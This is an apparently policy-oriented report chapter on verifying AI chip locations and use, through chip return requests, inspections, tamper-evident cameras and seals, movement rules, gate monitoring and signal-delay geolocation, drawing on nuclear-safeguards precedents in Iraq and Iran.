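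A chip without power cannot attest to anything, so servers still in boxes need a different check. Inspectors could pick a few boxes and have the servers inside connected and tested while they watch. A stricter rule would require the buyer to install chips within a fixed time after delivery. Inspectors could also visit the data centre named in a lease and ask its owner to confirm the agreement. Accepting the operator's photographs does not count as an inspection.

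### Random return requests

Inspectors can also have operators send them chips. Under a random return request, a government picks serial numbers from a chip registry and orders the owners to hand over those chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and delivery to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check each chip against the records and send it back. A missing or late chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a visit.

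Return requests save inspectors a lot of travel. A random sample of 300 chips might be spread over 60 data centres and require 60 visits, whereas the owners could post all 300 in the same week. Owners also don't have to let inspectors into their buildings. Data centres already replace chips that fail, so an occasional request should add little work. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the government could lend replacements from a reserve stock. Returning a chip also exposes few secrets, because its working memory empties when the power goes off.

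The receiving office needs secure storage, a standard procedure for accepting chips, and staff who can recognise a substitute. An operator might move the label from a missing chip to another chip, or send a replica with the right markings. Reading the serial number would not expose either trick, but switching the chip on and checking its identity through attestation should expose both. Avellar and Grunewald propose limiting the cost by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

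A chip that arrives on time must have been close enough to get there, but it need not have been in the declared building. Much of Asia is within a few hours' flight of Singapore, so a smuggler might be able to bring back a diverted chip before the deadline. The requirement to use an established courier shows only where the parcel began its journey. How hard this would be depends on who has the chip. A company that has moved chips to its own data centre across a border can remove one and fly it back. A broker who has sold them to a customer in China would have to persuade the customer to give one up, then get it through customs, twice if the customer wanted it back.

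Return requests are better at detecting large-scale smuggling than small diversions by a well-organised operator. If an operator had diverted half of its 100,000 chips, a request for 300 would include about 150 that it had to bring back within two days. If it had diverted 1,000, it would have to bring back only about three.

Return requests can also conflict with the physical protection of the chips. To remove one chip from a sealed rack, the operator has to open the rack, which would trigger a tamper-responsive enclosure just as an attack would. If several chips share a tray, the operator may have to send the whole tray. Return requests work best with enclosures around single chips or trays, because the operator can send the enclosure with the chips still inside.

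| Question | On a visit | With a returned chip |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chip in its declared place? | Yes, on the day of the visit | It was close enough to meet the deadline |
| Is it genuine? | Attestation can show this if the chip has power | Attestation can show this on the inspector's own equipment |
| Has anyone altered it? | Inspectors can find visible traces | A laboratory can look much more closely |
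| What is it running? | Little evidence without activity logs | Nothing current, though stored logs may show past work |

Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections and return requests as highly effective, meaning state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find them hard to evade. They based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on tests. Nobody yet uses return requests to enforce export controls. The high rating for inspections makes sense only if inspectors do much more than the Super Micro auditors allegedly did.

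### Getting in, and protecting secrets

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the state that controls the territory lets them. Wasil and colleagues therefore classify inspections as "access-dependent", unlike satellite images or intelligence work, which don't need permission. Inspectors can often get permission to check ordinary exports because the buyer wants the goods. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks commercial arms sales before licensing, before shipment and after delivery, and has uncovered violations. A state that already has its chips has less reason to cooperate, unless it wants to inspect its rival's data centres in return.

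Even a cooperative state may show inspectors only part of what it has. The International Atomic Energy Agency used to concentrate on routine checks at particular facilities. Avellar and Grunewald note that this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a broader range of information about each state as a whole. Inspectors of AI chips could miss unregistered data centres in the same way.

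Operators also have legitimate secrets to protect. An inspector who walks through a data centre may learn how a company connects and cools its chips, how many it has assigned to a project, and who its customers are. At a military site, the layout alone could help an enemy plan an attack. Inspectors may even be spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping, so a state that objects to inspections for fear of spying may be sincere.

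The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the problem through managed access. When one member suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, including a military one. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to checking whether particular substances are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is not evidence of a violation.

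Much of this would carry over to a data centre. The operator could turn off screens, cover network equipment and customer names, and let inspectors choose some racks at random. The inspectors could test chips with a device that both sides had examined beforehand and that reported only a pass or fail, much as the Convention limits chemical analysis. They would learn very little about the operator's business but could still expose a large violation.

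The inspectors have to keep control of that choice. The Super Micro defendants, for example, are accused of deciding what the auditors would see. Covering equipment is also harder to accept when inspecting computers than when inspecting a chemical plant, where a covered tank may have nothing to do with weapons. A covered rack might contain the chips the inspectors came to find. At a minimum, they would need to use weight, heat or power measurements to establish that a covered rack could not hold undeclared AI chips, and an operator could object that even these measurements reveal too much.

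Inspections under the Convention also start slowly by the standards of computing. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. The Convention provides for monitoring of vehicles that leave in the meantime, which would make it difficult to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but the operator would have more than four days to delete software and records. The delay therefore matters less for finding registered chips, which the operator has to produce anyway, than for finding out what they have been running.

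A right to inspect military data centres might also go unused for political reasons, since a state that requests an inspection risks an open quarrel and may find nothing. No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years after it took effect in 1997. Routine random inspections would avoid part of this problem because they would not imply an accusation.

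A neutral inspection site would also keep inspectors out of sensitive buildings. The operator would deliver randomly chosen chips to a laboratory in a third country, where experts from both sides could examine them together and watch each other work. This resembles a return request, but a rival state would be unlikely to deliver its chips to an American embassy. The laboratory could also use better instruments than inspectors can carry into a data centre.

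The operator might still refuse to put such a chip back into service, for fear that the other side had tampered with it. The simplest solution would be for the inspecting side to keep the chip and pay for a replacement, and the laboratory could then take the chip apart. Keeping chips suits a small sample of valuable evidence better than a programme that calls in thousands of chips a year. Laboratory testing also leaves the building unexamined, so it cannot show whether there were unregistered chips nearby.

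### Who would carry out the inspections

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security does this job. According to Avellar and Grunewald, as of July 2026 a relatively small budget and outdated technology made it hard for the bureau to carry out even its existing checks. They don't say how many inspectors it has or how many visits it makes. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, but they think even this would not be enough. The money also has to pay for licensing and enforcement for all other goods with both civilian and military uses. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than five times the requested amount.

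In March 2026, US officials suggested making on-site inspections a condition of very large chip orders. Avellar and Grunewald describe the rules as of July and mention no such requirement. They consider physical inspections too expensive for routine use and would reserve them for high-risk exports or cases where a cheaper check has revealed something suspicious. Remote video checks could cover some of the remaining sites.

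Avellar and Grunewald propose that the bureau accredit independent auditors, which would allow more inspections without hiring many more officials. These auditors could review documents, visit data centres and file reports in a standard form, while the bureau's staff concentrated on suspicious cases. No such accreditation system exists yet. It would need access to government shipping records, as well as rules on who may see the results.

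The main risk is that the auditor will want to please the company. Operators who choose and pay their own auditors have reason to prefer lenient ones, and the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment is an example of what could result. The bureau could reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, rotating them regularly and repeating some of their inspections without warning. If it repeated 5 per cent of inspections at random, an auditor who had filed 20 false reports would have about a 64 per cent chance of being checked on at least one. The threat of losing accreditation would then be some deterrent, provided that the second inspection was prompt and thorough enough to find what the auditor had concealed.

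An agreement between rival states would need a different arrangement, because neither side would trust auditors accredited only by the other. Both governments could approve a common list of inspectors, or send mixed teams in which each side watched the other. Mixed teams would be harder for an operator to bribe or deceive. But they would also bring a rival's experts into the building, so an operator with secrets to protect would have even more reason to insist on managed access or a neutral site.

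## Cameras and seals

Cameras and seals preserve continuity of knowledge between inspections. If inspectors counted the chips in a hall in March, and an unbroken record shows that nobody has opened a rack or carried anything out since, they don't need to count the chips again in June. Nuclear inspectors have used this approach for decades and have most of the practical experience with it.

Inspectors can also use the record to decide which chips to sample. In the fictional data centre with 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 has a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of ten altered chips. If cameras and seals show that technicians opened 500 four-chip trays over the year and no others, any chips physically altered in that time must be among the 2,000 in those trays. A random sample of 300 from those 2,000 has about an 80 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten. This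 works only if the record has no gaps, because after a week without cameras the altered chips could again be anywhere among the 100,000.

Inspectors could instead stay at a facility at all times. Wasil and colleagues describe this as continuous monitoring and note that the START I nuclear treaty provided for it at specific sites. But keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time staff, and one person cannot see every rack in a large hall.

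### Who controls the camera

Data centres already have security cameras, but the operator decides where they point and can delete or replace the recordings, so the footage is poor evidence when the operator is under suspicion. It can still help investigators who obtain it without the operator's cooperation.

An inspector can install separate cameras and keep control of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that international inspectors count the chips in a data centre, then set up cameras to make sure the declared chips do not leave. Governments could do this with existing equipment, as long as the host lets the inspectors in. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras, which they see as easier to scale up than visits.

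Avellar and Grunewald describe two cheaper methods for checking exported chips. In a live remote inspection, an auditor connects on a scheduled day to fixed cameras in the data centre to view the server rooms, rack labels and serial numbers. In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's instructions, for example to open a particular rack, find a chip by its serial number or hold up a code the auditor has just made up. Walkthroughs suit buildings where nobody can install fixed cameras, and auditors can also use them to follow up a warning from another source.

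| Arrangement | Who controls it | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's security cameras | The operator | Whatever the operator chooses to record and hand over | The operator can alter or delete recordings |
| Cameras installed by an inspector | The inspector | Movement around the racks, day and night | The host can remove them |
| Live remote inspection | The auditor controls the video stream, the operator the building | Fixed views during the session, or longer if the cameras keep running | The operator knows when the session will take place |
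| Auditor-directed walkthrough | The operator's staff hold the camera, the auditor directs them | Any rack the auditor asks to see, for as long as the session lasts | Staff can stage what the camera sees |

Avellar and Grunewald rate both remote methods as medium in effectiveness, below on-site inspections and return requests. A walkthrough would have been harder to fake than the photographs and videos that an auditor allegedly accepted in the Super Micro case, but replicas with convincing labels might still have passed if the auditor had asked only to see labels. To catch them, the auditor would have had to ask for a working machine and an attestation from its chips. Even then, it is hard to be sure over a video link that the attestation came from the machine on the screen.

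### Making a recording that both sides can trust

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the most experience using cameras in buildings it doesn't control. A course text from ESARDA (2021), the European association for research on nuclear safeguards, attributes the design requirements for such equipment mainly to the need to leave it unattended. The host has unsupervised access to the camera for months, much as an operator does to an AI chip.

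*Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016) describes how the IAEA's cameras are protected against tampering and power loss. The housing reveals tampering, and long-lasting batteries keep the camera running if the power fails. Inside, a protected core holds the image sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys, with a mechanism that actively senses interference. Three layers of cryptography protect the data. The cameras watch storage areas, spent fuel ponds, and every point through which nuclear material can pass. At the time, the agency had more than 1,400 of them worldwide.

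A camera for chips would need the same kind of protection. Avellar and Grunewald want each camera's hardware to hold an identity certificate, a cryptographic credential that lets an auditor confirm the footage came from that camera. Signed timestamps and location data make it harder to pass off an old recording as a live one. A signature shows which camera took a picture, but the scene in front of the lens could still be staged. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore place every camera within view of at least one other, so that anyone who covers or opens one camera appears on another's recording.

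No company sells cameras of IAEA quality on the open market. As a substitute, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a commercial Axis model with a security chip and digital certificates, although they could not confirm that it adds the time and place to its footage. Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016), in *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, wrote that the IAEA had developed its then-current camera technology around 2007, first used it in 2010, and expected to need new cameras from 2025 because the old ones would be obsolete. They wanted the successor to last at least ten years. An agreement on AI chips would need a budget for replacing its cameras and a host willing to let inspectors in to do it.

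How quickly inspectors find a violation depends largely on where the recordings are stored. IAEA cameras either send data to the agency in real time or store it until inspectors come. An inspector watching a live feed could learn of an open rack within minutes, but if the recordings are kept on site and inspectors visit every three months, it might go unnoticed for that long. The host could also refuse to hand over recordings stored on site.

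As a compromise, the camera could keep its pictures on site but immediately send the inspector a hash of each one. If the operator later altered a picture, it would no longer match its hash. The inspector would also notice if the hashes stopped arriving. The operator could still withhold the pictures, but the inspector would know.

### Showing the racks without showing the work

Aarne and Petrie set two conditions for video monitoring of AI chips: it must show whether anyone is tampering with a cluster, and it must not reveal anything about what the cluster is computing. These conditions are fairly easy to reconcile because computation takes place inside closed chips. During a training run, a camera pointed down an aisle would record doors, trays and the people who handle them, but nothing about the model.

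Other things in a data centre do reveal information. Screens may show code or project names, and labels may name customers. The network cabling shows how many chips the operator has connected, which suggests what they are for. The flickering status lights on some network equipment can reveal some of the data passing through it.

Most of these leaks have simple remedies. The operator can keep screens out of view and cover the cables with opaque panels. The camera can have a fixed lens and no microphone, and it can take a still picture every few seconds, which is too slow to track a flickering light. The commercial camera that Avellar and Grunewald suggest can turn and zoom, which an auditor would find useful. A nervous operator would object to those features because the camera can be used to read a screen across the room.

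Stricter arrangements could limit who sees the pictures. The camera could process them internally and report only events, such as a rack door opening at a certain time. It could also encrypt the pictures so that viewing them requires one key from the inspector and another from the operator. An agreement would have to specify when the operator must supply its key, or the operator could withhold it whenever the pictures were incriminating.

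A camera cannot detect changes made over the network, such as an operator loading altered firmware from another building. The IAEA has a similar problem because its cameras record movement but not radiation. It installs radiation detectors alongside them and uses the pictures to find out what caused a change in the readings. For chips, cameras could be paired with attestation, or with the logs that Aarne and Petrie propose, in which each protected device records when it had power and the operator has to explain every interruption. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes connecting attestation, tamper-evident cameras and building entry records in a single system that outsiders could check. He says much of the technology exists, but nobody has written the standards that an agreement could refer to.

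### How seals work

A seal is a small device fastened across an opening so that anyone who goes in has to break or disturb it. Like a tamper-evident enclosure, it is useful only if somebody later checks it. Its advantage is that inspectors can fit it to existing hardware, such as the door of a rack holding chips whose makers never planned for inspection. Inspectors can also seal crates in transit, cabinets of spare parts and the cameras themselves.

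The IAEA had more than 23,000 seals in place in 2016. Most were metal caps, and the agency issued and checked about 16,000 of these a year. Each cap has a number, and the agency records the unique markings on its inner surfaces before issuing it. Inspectors replace the cap at their next visit and take the old one to headquarters, where staff compare its markings with the record, so the result isn't available until after the visit.

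Inspectors can check newer types of seal on the spot. The COBRA seal is a loop of fibre-optic cable with many cores. Closing it cuts some of the cores at random, which creates a pattern of light. An inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with the original picture. Another system makes a detailed laser map of the weld that closes a container and later scans the weld again to look for differences.

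One type of electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a fibre loop at short intervals and stores the time and length of every opening in an encrypted memory, which inspectors can read remotely. The operator may open and close the seal, and inspectors compare the recorded openings with the work the operator declared. This suits a data centre, where a metal cap on a rack would have to be broken for the first repair.

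Research at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that many seals in use, including sophisticated ones, were much easier to defeat than their users assumed. Designs have since improved. Each seal can have a random physical pattern that is hard to copy, inspectors can check it on site, and electronic seals keep checking themselves between visits. The agency also combines types, typically a metal cap seal with a COBRA seal, so that a violator has to deceive both. None of this proves that a seal would hold against a state laboratory with months to practise.

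### Cameras in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations set up a Special Commission to rid Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the commission placed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands to confirm that no prohibited activity took place there. Iraq could still have some shorter-range missiles, so the cameras had to help distinguish permitted tests from forbidden ones. Cameras work better for this with missile engines than with AI chips, because an engine's size and how long it burns are visible from outside.

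The cameras also recorded interference with the monitoring. In November 1997, the commission's chairman, Richard Butler, told the Security Council that equipment had been moved out of the cameras' view, and that lenses appeared to have been covered and lights switched off. The commission could tell that it had lost sight of the equipment, but it needed an on-site inspection to find out what had happened to it, and Iraq was preventing inspections.

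A second type of sensor makes this kind of interference harder. The Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking, used in nuclear verification, combines cameras with laser scanners that create an invisible boundary around guarded items and detect anything that crosses it. Avellar and Grunewald recommend something similar for data centres, because an operator would have to deceive several independent systems at once. They cite the system for its design and do not claim that it has caught a violation. Laser scanners also work in the dark. They record shapes without reading screens or labels, so an operator might accept one where a camera would reveal too much.

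### Iran ends the surveillance

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran let the IAEA monitor more than its ordinary safeguards agreement required. The additional cameras covered uranium mines, storage facilities and the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, according to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually stopped keeping its commitments.

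Iran at first let the cameras keep recording. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a temporary arrangement that began in February 2021. Inspectors serviced the cameras every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under the agency's seal. The agency could not view them unless Iran returned to the deal, when it would be able to reconstruct what it had missed. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* (2022) calls Iran's use of the recordings in the negotiations a "pressure tactic".

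The first permanent gap came four months later. In June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. It destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and Iran then removed the rest. Israel National News reported that the footage from the destroyed camera was missing. Iran told the agency that its security services were investigating whether the attackers had used the cameras. The agency's director general "categorically" rejected the idea, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*, a news report in Persian. Iran allowed replacements that December, after what an Iranian news outlet quoted by The Jerusalem Post called "judicial and security checks" on the damaged cameras. The agency could not be sure that the workshop had made nothing in those six months.

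On 8 June 2022, Iran told the agency that it would remove all 27 cameras installed under the deal, along with an enrichment monitor and a flow monitor for heavy water, a material used in some reactors. Inspectors began taking the cameras down the next day and left them in storage under seal with their data. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that about 40 other cameras stayed because Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement covered them. The agency estimated that it could still check Iran's declarations against the stored data if it got the cameras back within three to four weeks, but it did not get them back in that time.

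By September the prospects were worse, and IAEA (2022) expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's declared inventory even if Iran handed over every record and the records proved complete and accurate. Three years later, in *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA reported that it could never restore continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate.

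The agency's inspectors were still visiting the declared enrichment plants, where they counted 125 full-sized cascades (linked groups of centrifuges) with more than 20,000 machines. They also tracked the stock of enriched uranium, which the agency put at 9,874.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. But they could not tell how many other centrifuges Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities that same day, and the United States later joined in. The agency withdrew its inspectors, Iran suspended cooperation, and the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the uranium as well. In a report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had been to the Bushehr power plant in September but to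 no other facility. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in June 2025, so it could not place cameras there.

A gap in the surveillance of a data centre would be easier to repair, at least partly, than the one at Karaj. Registered chips are individually identified and their total is known, so inspectors can recount them and find out which are missing. They can't learn from a recount whether a chip left and came back, or what it was running. They may be able to tell whether someone opened it, if its enclosure retains the traces. A gap at a chip factory would be much more like the one at Karaj, because inspectors would no longer know how many chips there should be.

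The time limit would also be shorter. An operator with a fast method could open thousands of chips within days, so three or four weeks without cameras would be far too long. An agreement would have to treat the loss of cameras as urgent within hours. Since a host can always remove the cameras, the agreement would also have to settle beforehand what happens if a host does so.

### Repairs, false alarms and fake video

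Routine repairs make camera monitoring harder in a data centre than in a sealed store of nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, the fictional data centre would replace 450 of its 100,000 chips annually, a little more than one a day. Technicians would also open racks to fix cables, cooling and power supplies.

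On camera, most of this work looks the same as tampering. An operator could alter ten chips and hide them among the 450 replacements. Altering 1,000 would more than triple the number of chips that technicians handled, and inspectors would notice that from the totals alone.

An agreement could make repairs easier to distinguish from tampering. Technicians might have to announce each repair, keep the tray in view of a camera, work at a monitored bench, and have the chip attest to its identity afterwards. Inspectors would keep failed chips until they had examined them. If a tray went out of sight for an hour, its chips would go on the list for the next inspection. These rules would slow repairs, which is expensive when a single fault can stop thousands of chips. Operators would therefore press for exceptions in emergencies, which would give a covert violator a reason to arrange emergencies.

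Someone also has to review the pictures. IAEA cameras take stills at intervals between one second and ten minutes or more, depending on what they watch. Long intervals are enough in a store where moving anything requires a crane. A technician can remove a tray in minutes, so a data centre would need a picture every few seconds. The fictional data centre would have about 1,400 racks of 72 chips each. If each group of ten racks needed one camera in front and one behind, the data centre would need about 280 cameras. At one picture every ten seconds, they would produce about 2.4 million pictures a day. Five such data centres would need as many cameras as the IAEA had worldwide in 2016.

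Software has to do most of the review. The IAEA's programs pick out pictures with movement, and inspectors decide whether the activity fits what the operator declared. The IAEA expects to base its next review software on artificial intelligence. Movement is a weak filter in a building where people walk about all day. A better filter would compare every opening recorded by an electronic seal with the announced repairs and send inspectors only the openings that did not match. Reviewers would then depend on the software to notice any other problems, and an operator who learned what it missed could exploit the same flaw in every hall.

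Synthetic video is a newer threat. Avellar and Grunewald warn that software could replace a live feed with a fake one showing a compliant data centre. Unscripted requests during a session help, but they become less reliable as the software gets faster at generating convincing responses. Signing pictures inside a protected camera is a stronger defence, because a forger then needs the camera's key as well as a good imitation. This favours cameras the inspector installs over walkthroughs with a device the operator supplies.

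A camera may itself be compromised. The inspector worries that the operator has altered it, and the operator worries that it contains a hidden microphone or transmitter. Iran's suspicions after Karaj show that a host can cite this fear, sincerely or not, to keep cameras out for months. To reassure both sides, the inspector could bring more cameras than necessary and let the operator choose some at random to take apart. The inspector would install the others and could later remove a few at random for the same examination. Both sides might still miss a flaw hidden in the design of a component.

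Cameras in the halls will still have some blind spots, because they cannot see inside closed racks and equipment may block their view when technicians move it. Cameras at the gates, discussed again with the rules on moving chips, would record some of what the hall cameras miss.

### Deceiving one seal and deceiving thousands

Seals on AI chips may be useful even if researchers keep finding ways to defeat them. The usual argument is that defeating one seal in a demonstration is little evidence that someone could carry out a violation that needs thousands of chips. The violator would have to succeed every time, and somebody would have to stand in front of each rack, in view of the cameras, without an announced repair to explain it.

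This holds only under certain conditions. Suppose a skilled team has a 1 per cent chance of leaving a trace each time it defeats a seal, and that inspectors check every seal and recognise every trace. A violator who defeats one seal will probably go undetected, but one who defeats 1,000 will almost certainly leave at least one trace. However, 1,000 chips fit in 14 racks of 72, so if the seals are on the rack doors, the violator has to defeat only 14 of them and the chance of leaving a trace falls to 13 per cent. Large violations are therefore much easier to detect when each chip or tray has its own seal, though this means more seals to check and more to replace after repairs.

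The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. As with random sampling, checking more seals would not help against a state whose method left no trace. That state would still need time at the racks, so inspectors would have to rely on the cameras to detect the tampering. Large numbers of seals offer no protection against the theft of a model through a single chip, because one well-practised opening during a genuine repair may be enough.

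## Rules on moving chips

A movement rule requires every registered chip to stay at its declared site unless the operator notifies the registry of a transfer beforehand. The notice specifies which chips will move, where they are going, when, and with which carrier. The chips travel in tamper-evident packaging, and the recipient has a set time to confirm their arrival. If no confirmation comes, the registry lists the chips as missing and an investigation begins.

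The deadline for confirming delivery largely determines how long a diversion can go unnoticed. If recipients have 14 days, a smuggler who takes a crate at the airport has up to two weeks before anyone looks for it. A shorter deadline reduces that head start but causes more false alarms when customs offices hold cargo or airlines misplace it.

Confirmation also has to prove that the right goods arrived. A dishonest recipient can sign for a crate and forward it the same day, or fill the warehouse with replicas, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. A stricter rule would set two deadlines, perhaps three days to confirm that the crate arrived with its seals intact and 30 days to install the chips and verify their identity through attestation.

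### One chip from factory to scrap

A chip might start in a Taiwanese factory and end up in a Malaysian data centre. The factory prints many copies of the chip on a disc of silicon, and a packaging plant cuts the disc up, tests the pieces and mounts the good ones. A server maker builds the chip into a server and sells the server to a distributor, who may sell it to a reseller, who sells it to the data centre. Technicians may later remove the chip for repair. After some years the owner sells the chip second-hand or scraps it.

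| Stage | What inspectors can check | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication and packaging | Whether the number of finished chips fits the amount of silicon used | The plant can overstate how many chips failed their tests |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers, and attestation while the maker tests the server | Staff can help a customer disguise an order |
| Distribution and resale | Sales records and the seals on crates | The chip has no power and may change owners several times |
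| Data centre | Location, by visits, cameras and remote checks | The operator may never install the chip |
| Repair | The chip's identity before it leaves and when it returns | The operator can report a working chip as faulty |
| Resale or destruction | A new registry entry, or destruction in front of a witness | The operator can report a working chip as destroyed |

The chain of custody is weakest between the server maker and the data centre where the chip is first switched on. Until then the chip cannot produce any attestation, and each sale adds a company that can lie about the next one. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Grunewald describing the usual method, in which a shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears,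 leaving nobody to punish under a rule that holds the last registered owner responsible.

Chips can still be diverted after they reach a real data centre, so an inspection in the first month could find nothing wrong. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later exported them again, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

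Chip disposal gets less attention, but it involves many chips. If all 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count failed at the 0.45 per cent a year seen at the American supercomputing centre, owners would replace about 91,000 a year. If one in ten of those still worked, about 9,000 usable chips a year could leave the registry as scrap. An inspector can prevent this by collecting the discarded chips, or by checking each one's identity and watching someone crush it.

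### How many chips smugglers move

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, since buyer and seller both hide the sale. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Epoch AI's tally of smuggling allegations reached the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods and count chips differently, so their rough similarity is only weak evidence for either.

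Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China within three months. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 33,000 chips, or twice as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. Grunewald says shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go straight into a data centre's racks.

Prosecutions used to suggest a much smaller trade. TRT World reported that smuggling rings had been charged with trying to send more than $160 million worth of processors to China, or about 5,000 chips at the same price. The Super Micro indictment later described a scheme involving servers worth about fifteen times as much. The number of prosecutions depends on how hard investigators look, so it is a poor guide to the size of the trade.

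None of these figures covers 2026, when the law changed what counted as smuggling. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for licensed sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Legal sales should reduce demand for smuggled chips of the same class, but not for smuggled chips of the newer Blackwell generation, which Chinese companies still cannot buy legally.

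### Watching the gate

Inspectors who cannot watch every rack in a data centre can watch its exits instead. The United States and the Soviet Union used this method at missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Soviet inspectors watched the exits of a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned American Pershing II, while American inspectors did the same at the missile factory in Votkinsk, east of Moscow.

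Votkinsk was the harder case because it was still making missiles. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and went on assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. The Americans had to make sure nothing leaving as an SS-25 was really an SS-20. Up to 30 inspectors lived near the plant and watched the gate day and night. They could measure any vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile, X-ray the missile canisters, and have a limited number opened each year.

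In March 1990, during a dispute over the X-ray equipment, the Soviet side moved missiles out of the Votkinsk plant without letting the American inspectors scan them. The two governments settled the dispute, and a later treaty kept the inspectors there until 2009.

Gate monitoring lets inspectors see what leaves a site without seeing what happens inside, which would also matter to the owner of a data centre. Inspectors at Votkinsk stayed out of the assembly halls, and those at a data centre could stay out of the server rooms. They would compare the chips going out with the transfers the operator had announced, and treat any unannounced chip as a violation.

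Chips are much harder to spot than missiles because one fits in a rucksack. Inspectors at a data centre would have to scan parcels and people as well as lorries, and many operators would object to a foreign official searching their staff. Large diversions are still difficult to hide, however. An operator who wanted to remove 1,000 chips quickly would have to get 14 full racks, or 250 four-chip trays, through the gate. A technician who smuggled out one chip a day would need almost three years to remove as many.

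Copying the Votkinsk staffing level of 30 inspectors per site everywhere would be far too expensive. Covering 200 large data centres would take 6,000 people, more than twenty times the number of nuclear inspectors that Shavit counted at the IAEA. Covering the factories would be more affordable, because two dozen chip plants would need only 720 inspectors, and fewer if scanners and cameras did most of the checking. An inspector at a factory gate also sees new chips before they pass to the distributors, where custody is weakest.

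### Measuring distance by delay

A chip that is switched on can help to prove where it is. The technique relies on servers at known locations, called landmarks. A landmark asks the chip for an attestation and measures how long the signed answer takes to arrive. Since the signal cannot exceed a known speed, the delay puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

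The division by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the landmark.

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the limit, so a chip can look farther away than it is even when nobody is cheating. The landmark can reduce this error by repeating the test and keeping the shortest time. The designers can also subtract the signing time if they are sure the operator cannot shorten it.

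Checking a chip's location by signal delay is hard to cheat because an operator can add delay but cannot remove the time the signal needs to travel. If a smuggler takes a chip from Malaysia to Shanghai and relays the landmark's signals to it, the replies arrive late. The operator can make a nearby chip look distant by adding delay, but that only attracts suspicion.

Radio and laser links through the air carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so an operator with a very direct link could answer within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 kilometres away. A cautious inspector would use this higher speed to calculate how far away the chips could be, and accept a looser limit.

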